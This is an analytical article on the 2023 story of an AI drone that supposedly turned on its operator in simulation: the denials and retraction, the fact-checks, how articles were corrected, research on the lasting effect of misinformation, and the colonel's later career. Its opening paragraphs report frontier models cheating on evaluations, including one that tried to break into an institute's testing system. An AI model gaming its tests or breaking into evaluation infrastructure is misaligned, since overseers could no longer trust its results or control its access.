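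There are many real cases of later AI systems exploiting the way they were scored. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs on ordinary tasks and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat on cybersecurity tests.

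Unlike the imagined drone, these agents run on large language models trained on a great deal of text about tests and loopholes, so they can come up with a workaround without first stumbling on it over thousands of runs. They also worked with files, code and websites, and had no weapons. The closest parallel to the communication tower in Hamilton's story is a case in which a model ran code on an outside service to try to break into the institute's testing system. The institute had accidentally made that task impossible to solve legitimately.

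## How the denial and retraction were received

Hamilton and the Air Force withdrew the story within about a day of its spreading online, but their explanations didn't match. Ann Stefanek, a spokesperson at Air Force headquarters in the Pentagon, issued the first denial to the news site Insider. Hamilton then contacted the RAeS, which added his correction to its summit report on 2 June. The RAeS also emailed the correction to Motherboard, Vice's technology section. Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator* reproduced part of that email. Stefanek gave The War Zone a revised statement, and later in June an unnamed Air Force spokesperson replied to questions from DefenseScoop.

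| Who spoke | Date and channel | What they denied | How they explained the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stefanek | By 2 June, to Insider | That the Department of the Air Force had run "any such AI-drone simulations" | Hamilton's comments were "taken out of context" and "meant to be anecdotal" |
| Hamilton | 2 June, through the RAeS | That the Air Force had tested weaponised AI "in this way (real or simulated)" | He "mis-spoke" about a thought experiment "from outside the military" |
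| Stefanek | 2 June, to The War Zone | The same as before | "a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation" |
| Unnamed spokesperson | Later in June, to DefenseScoop | Nothing further | "inaccurate reporting" |

The claim that Hamilton's words were "taken out of context" blames journalists, while his own explanation, that he "mis-spoke", puts the blame on him. If journalists had quoted him out of context, the full talk would show that he meant something else, whereas a misstatement would appear in the full talk too. His explanation fits the printed quotations better, because little context other than an opening like "imagine that" could make "We were training it in simulation" a hypothetical.

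Stefanek still gave both explanations in her statement to Full Fact, calling the story a hypothetical thought experiment and repeating that the colonel's comments had been taken out of context. Losey and Demarest (2023) quoted the same combination in *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral*. Her word "anecdotal" was also confusing, since an anecdote is usually a short account of something that happened. She presumably meant that Hamilton had told the story to illustrate a point.

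In its response to DefenseScoop, the Air Force again blamed the press. Some of the reporting was inaccurate, especially where outlets took Hamilton's "we" to mean the Air Force. But reporters hadn't invented the simulation, and Hamilton had already accepted that the mistake was his.

Hamilton's denial was also broader than Stefanek's. The Society's summary of it ruled out "an actual USAF real-world simulation", a muddled phrase that could allow for some other kind of simulation, but the words "real or simulated" exclude that too. Neither he nor Stefanek addressed what a contractor, a university or another country's military might have run.

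### Who devised the scenario

The only clue to the scenario's author is Hamilton's phrase "from outside the military". Neither he nor Stefanek named a person, an institution or a publication. The War Zone said it was still trying to find out the context of the thought experiment, and Full Fact didn't know where outside the military it had started. Nobody appears to have publicly traced its origin since.

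Improve the News, a site that publishes competing interpretations of news stories, included one that attributes Hamilton's scenario to Bostrom's paperclip maximiser. It offered no evidence for this, and Hamilton's correction doesn't mention Bostrom, whose scenario has no drone, operator or tower. The robot in the paper *The Off-Switch Game* is a closer match, but nothing connects Hamilton's story with that paper either.

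Several people continued to treat the thought experiment as the military's own work. A caption in Losey and Demarest's article called it a thought experiment "from the service". Horowitz, the Pentagon policy official, presented it as an example of his department "taking safety seriously". Shanahan thought it showed the Air Force working through what might go wrong. If Hamilton's correction is right, someone else thought of the problem, and the episode shows only that one colonel considered it worth repeating to an audience.

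Two fact-checking organisations examined the claim, and neither had much more evidence than Hamilton's and Stefanek's statements. Full Fact published its check on 2 June and added Stefanek's statement three days later. It said it could not verify which simulations the Air Force or its partners had run. It concluded that there was no evidence the incident had happened as first described, since the source of the story had backtracked. Its verdict still called the Air Force "the original source of this claim", although the source was one officer speaking at a conference. The first news reports had also attributed Hamilton's account to the Air Force.

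Tuquero (2023) examined an Instagram video from 2 June for the American site PolitiFact, in *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation in which military drone killed operator*. In the video, a man whom the post identified as the YouTuber Philip DeFranco told the story as fact. Tuquero wrote to DeFranco and Stefanek, but neither replied. She rated the claim "False" based on the Society's notice and Stefanek's statement to Insider. Full Fact's wording is more exact, because nobody outside the Air Force could check its records. The practical difference is small, though, because Hamilton was the only witness and nothing supported his account once he withdrew it.

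### Believing the colonel or his correction

Hamilton's position made Stefanek's initial denial easier to doubt, since a colonel who commanded the test group at Eglin might well know more about an obscure test there than a Pentagon spokesperson. By the same reasoning, his retraction should have counted for far more than the denial. The War Zone put the retraction in its headline but kept a passage at the end of the article doubting how much headquarters would know.

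Other outlets reported the retraction with open suspicion. The Daily Beast's *Air Force Now Claims Its Simulated AI Drone DIDN'T Try to Kill Anyone* described Hamilton as "backtracking". It also said he had told the conference that "the Air Force" was training the AI, although the printed quotation read "we". The Western Journal's *Air Force Colonel Denies AI Drone Killed Pilot So It Could Accomplish Its Mission* used the phrase "now claims" for his account. OODA Loop, a security news site, used "backtracks" in its headline, and Jalopnik put "Misspoke" in quotation marks. Gizmodo, by contrast, treated the affair as a viral story that had "swiftly imploded".

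The phrase "now claims" suggests that Hamilton's earlier version was the true one. Reporters had some reason to think so, because people seldom volunteer a story that embarrasses their employer, and the correction suited the Air Force much better than the original did. But the correction embarrassed Hamilton, who had to admit that he, the service's chief of AI test, had told a professional audience about a test that never took place. Both accounts came from him. Vice had written on 1 June that he "revealed" the test, and it is hard to see why his word should have been good enough then and suspect a day later.

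### The suspicion of a cover-up

Improve the News also printed the opposite reading, that a very similar drone attack "did happen" and that the Air Force had tried to blur the story. It cited "another report" from the London summit as support, about a drone that attacked the command tower. The tower attack was the second half of Hamilton's anecdote, so the site had counted one source twice.

Other grounds for suspicion are stronger. Hamilton had spoken as a participant. The official explanations changed, and no one named the author of the thought experiment, though that would have easily settled the matter. A purely virtual test might have involved only a few people. Learning software for the Valkyrie was training in simulation around that time, so the general setting was real. Hamilton was also a serving officer, and if the Air Force had wanted to hide a test, it would probably have told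 him to say exactly what he said. His retraction is therefore weaker evidence than one from someone who had no superiors to answer to.

But some facts count against a cover-up. Hamilton told the story to a hall of delegates, with journalists present, which would be odd if the result were secret. If the test was not secret and the Air Force buried it only after the headlines, the people who built the simulation would have known the denial was false, and a single log file or email could have exposed it. More than three years later, no colleague, contractor or document appears to have contradicted the denial in public. That silence is some evidence for the denial, though weaker if the test was a small experiment on someone's workstation than if it was a large programme.

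The Air Force also had little apparent motive to hide a real test. Test organisations exist to find dangerous flaws early, so it could have presented such a result as a success. An officer under orders to bury a test might have been expected to drop the subject, but in the same correction Hamilton insisted that the outcome was plausible and that the example illustrated "real-world challenges".

The story's technical gaps also suggest that Hamilton was retelling someone else's scenario. His version is inconsistent about whether the drone needed a "yes" to fire or only the absence of a "no", which an engineer who had watched the test would probably have known. Such inconsistencies tend to appear when a story passes through several tellers. A cover-up remains possible, but a much simpler explanation is that Hamilton slipped into "we" during the retelling. Scharre similarly described the episode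 as a colonel making a point about AI safety in a way that "was not very precise".

### What happened to the articles

Newsrooms corrected their articles in very different ways. The War Zone's staff replaced the headline and put the retraction near the top, but passages soon after it still treat the test as real, including one that calls it "extremely worrying". Willison added a bracketed update directly below the passage he had quoted, so readers see the correction with the quotation. His update describes the thought experiment as "intentionally designed" to show how things could go wrong, which is a reasonable guess, but nobody has identified the experiment's author.

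Tom's Hardware added a paragraph saying that the story "has now been dipped in quicksand" but kept a headline saying the simulation "Reportedly Turned on Its Human Operator". Task & Purpose still has the headline "Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation". The Air Force as an institution never said so, and its only official statements are denials.

Some surviving headlines are more misleading. OutKick's *AI Military Drone 'Kills' Human Operator During Test, Signals Major Issue* puts "Kills" in quotation marks, but TweakTown's *AI-powered drone kills US military official during training exercise* presents the death as real. That would be false even if Hamilton's first account had been true, because nobody had claimed that a real person died. TweakTown's article mentions a simulation, but people who see only the headline in a search result or a shared link won't know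 that.

The story seems to survive as fact mainly through these old pages. It is hard to find a clear case from 2024 to 2026 of a news outlet newly reporting it as a real test. The lack of such reports is weak evidence about what people believe privately or post on social media, where a story can be repeated for years without anyone counting.

Research on corrections suggests that misinformation has, on average, only a slight influence after it is corrected. *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a remaining influence, measured as a correlation, of r = −0.05. Zero would have meant that the corrections had removed the effect completely. The remaining effect accounts for about a quarter of one per cent of the variation in people's responses. The p-value was 0.045, just under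 the usual threshold of 0.05, so it is not very certain that any effect remains.

Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked better when they came from the source of the misinformation, as Hamilton's did. They worked worse when people had attributed the misinformation to a credible source, had seen it several times before the correction, or had to wait for the correction. Hamilton was a credible source, and many people must have seen the story more than once on 1 June. The delegates in London waited about ten days for the correction, but most people online waited only a day or so. Hamilton's authority therefore probably made the false version harder to correct, while withdrawing it himself made it easier. No study measured which effect was larger in his case.

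Corrections also worked better when they were coherent and fitted the audience's view of the world. Calling the story a "thought experiment" gave people an explanation to replace the test, but it was incomplete because no author was identified and there was a competing claim that the remarks had been taken out of context. Shanahan believed that for people who already distrusted the military, "Once the retraction came, well, it didn't matter." He had no survey to support this, though it agrees with the general finding about worldview.

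Psychologists still disagree about how well corrections work. In December 2025, Chan and Albarracin (2025) defended their meta-analysis in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* against critics who argued that corrections of false scientific claims do succeed. These results also apply here only to a limited extent. Researchers can make sure that participants in a laboratory study read the correction, but someone who saw a screenshot on 1 June and then lost interest may never have seen Hamilton's.

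### Hamilton after June 2023

Shanahan was Hamilton's most prominent defender. He told DefenseScoop it was unfair to dismiss Hamilton as a "crazy colonel" when he had worked so closely on responsible AI, and said that "poor Cinco" had "absorbed shots from all quarters". He wanted the Air Force to put Hamilton in a room with twenty defence reporters and let him explain the story and how the military tests AI. He doubted that this would happen, and called the affair "a lost opportunity". Scharre thought the Defense Department too often put up a "defensive shield" when it should engage, though he could see why it did so in this case. Probasco worried that the story had made it harder for the department to persuade people that it was moving cautiously.

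DefenseScoop had asked the Air Force for an interview with Hamilton and for more information about what had happened. The Air Force blamed "inaccurate reporting" and added only that it would "continue to look for opportunities to share information" about AI. A briefing of the kind Shanahan proposed could have established whose thought experiment it was and how Hamilton had introduced it. The Air Force's refusal to offer one gave people who suspected a hidden test something to cite, but it isn't evidence of such a test, since press offices commonly try to let embarrassing stories die.

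Hamilton kept his posts and continued to speak about AI in public. After the Valkyrie's flight in July 2023, he appeared on the aviation museum podcast Behind the Wings. The museum's summary of the episode attributes the fear of AI partly to a "Hollywood Bias" and describes AI as software that must follow narrow rules set by humans. This is much more reassuring than the drone story he told in London, in which the trainers' rules failed twice, though the two positions are compatible if the guardrails are good enough.

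*AI-enabled Valkyrie drone teases future of US Air Force fleet* (Demarest, 18 January 2024) quoted Hamilton on a future in which a fighter pilot flies with several drones. At about the same time, the Air Force's own magazine interviewed him as both commander of the 96th Operations Group and chief of AI test and operations. In the introduction, Eddins complained that the arts and social media show AI systems turning violently on their creators, but didn't mention the famous example Hamilton had given seven months earlier. The Air Force still wanted Hamilton to explain AI to its own people, whatever it thought of the London talk in private.

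Hamilton has since retired from the Air Force and now hosts The Fighter Pilot Podcast. The biography on the podcast's website calls him a leading figure in AI and autonomy, lists chief of AI test as his most recent military post, and says he flew alongside an uncrewed jet the first time an AI agent took control of one. It does not mention the rogue drone story. He also advises technology companies and chairs the advisory board of Gravity Industries, which makes jet suits.

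Hamilton's *Unlocking the Last 20%* (2026) is a self-help book, based on his career, about reaching one's full potential. The publisher advertises it as lessons from flying, combat missions and autonomous aircraft, not as an account of the drone affair. He promoted it in a long interview, 10 Percent True's *Will AI Replace Fighter Pilots?*, which covers the ethical limits on AI weapons and the use of millions of simulations to test them. One chapter of the recording, almost eight minutes long, is titled "Thought Exercise Presentation". That could refer to the London talk or to an exercise that Hamilton sets for the host. The next chapter is about how to make sure "the AI Drone Doesn't Hit the Bus", which fits a new example about a drone and a bus at least as well as the old one about an operator and a tower.
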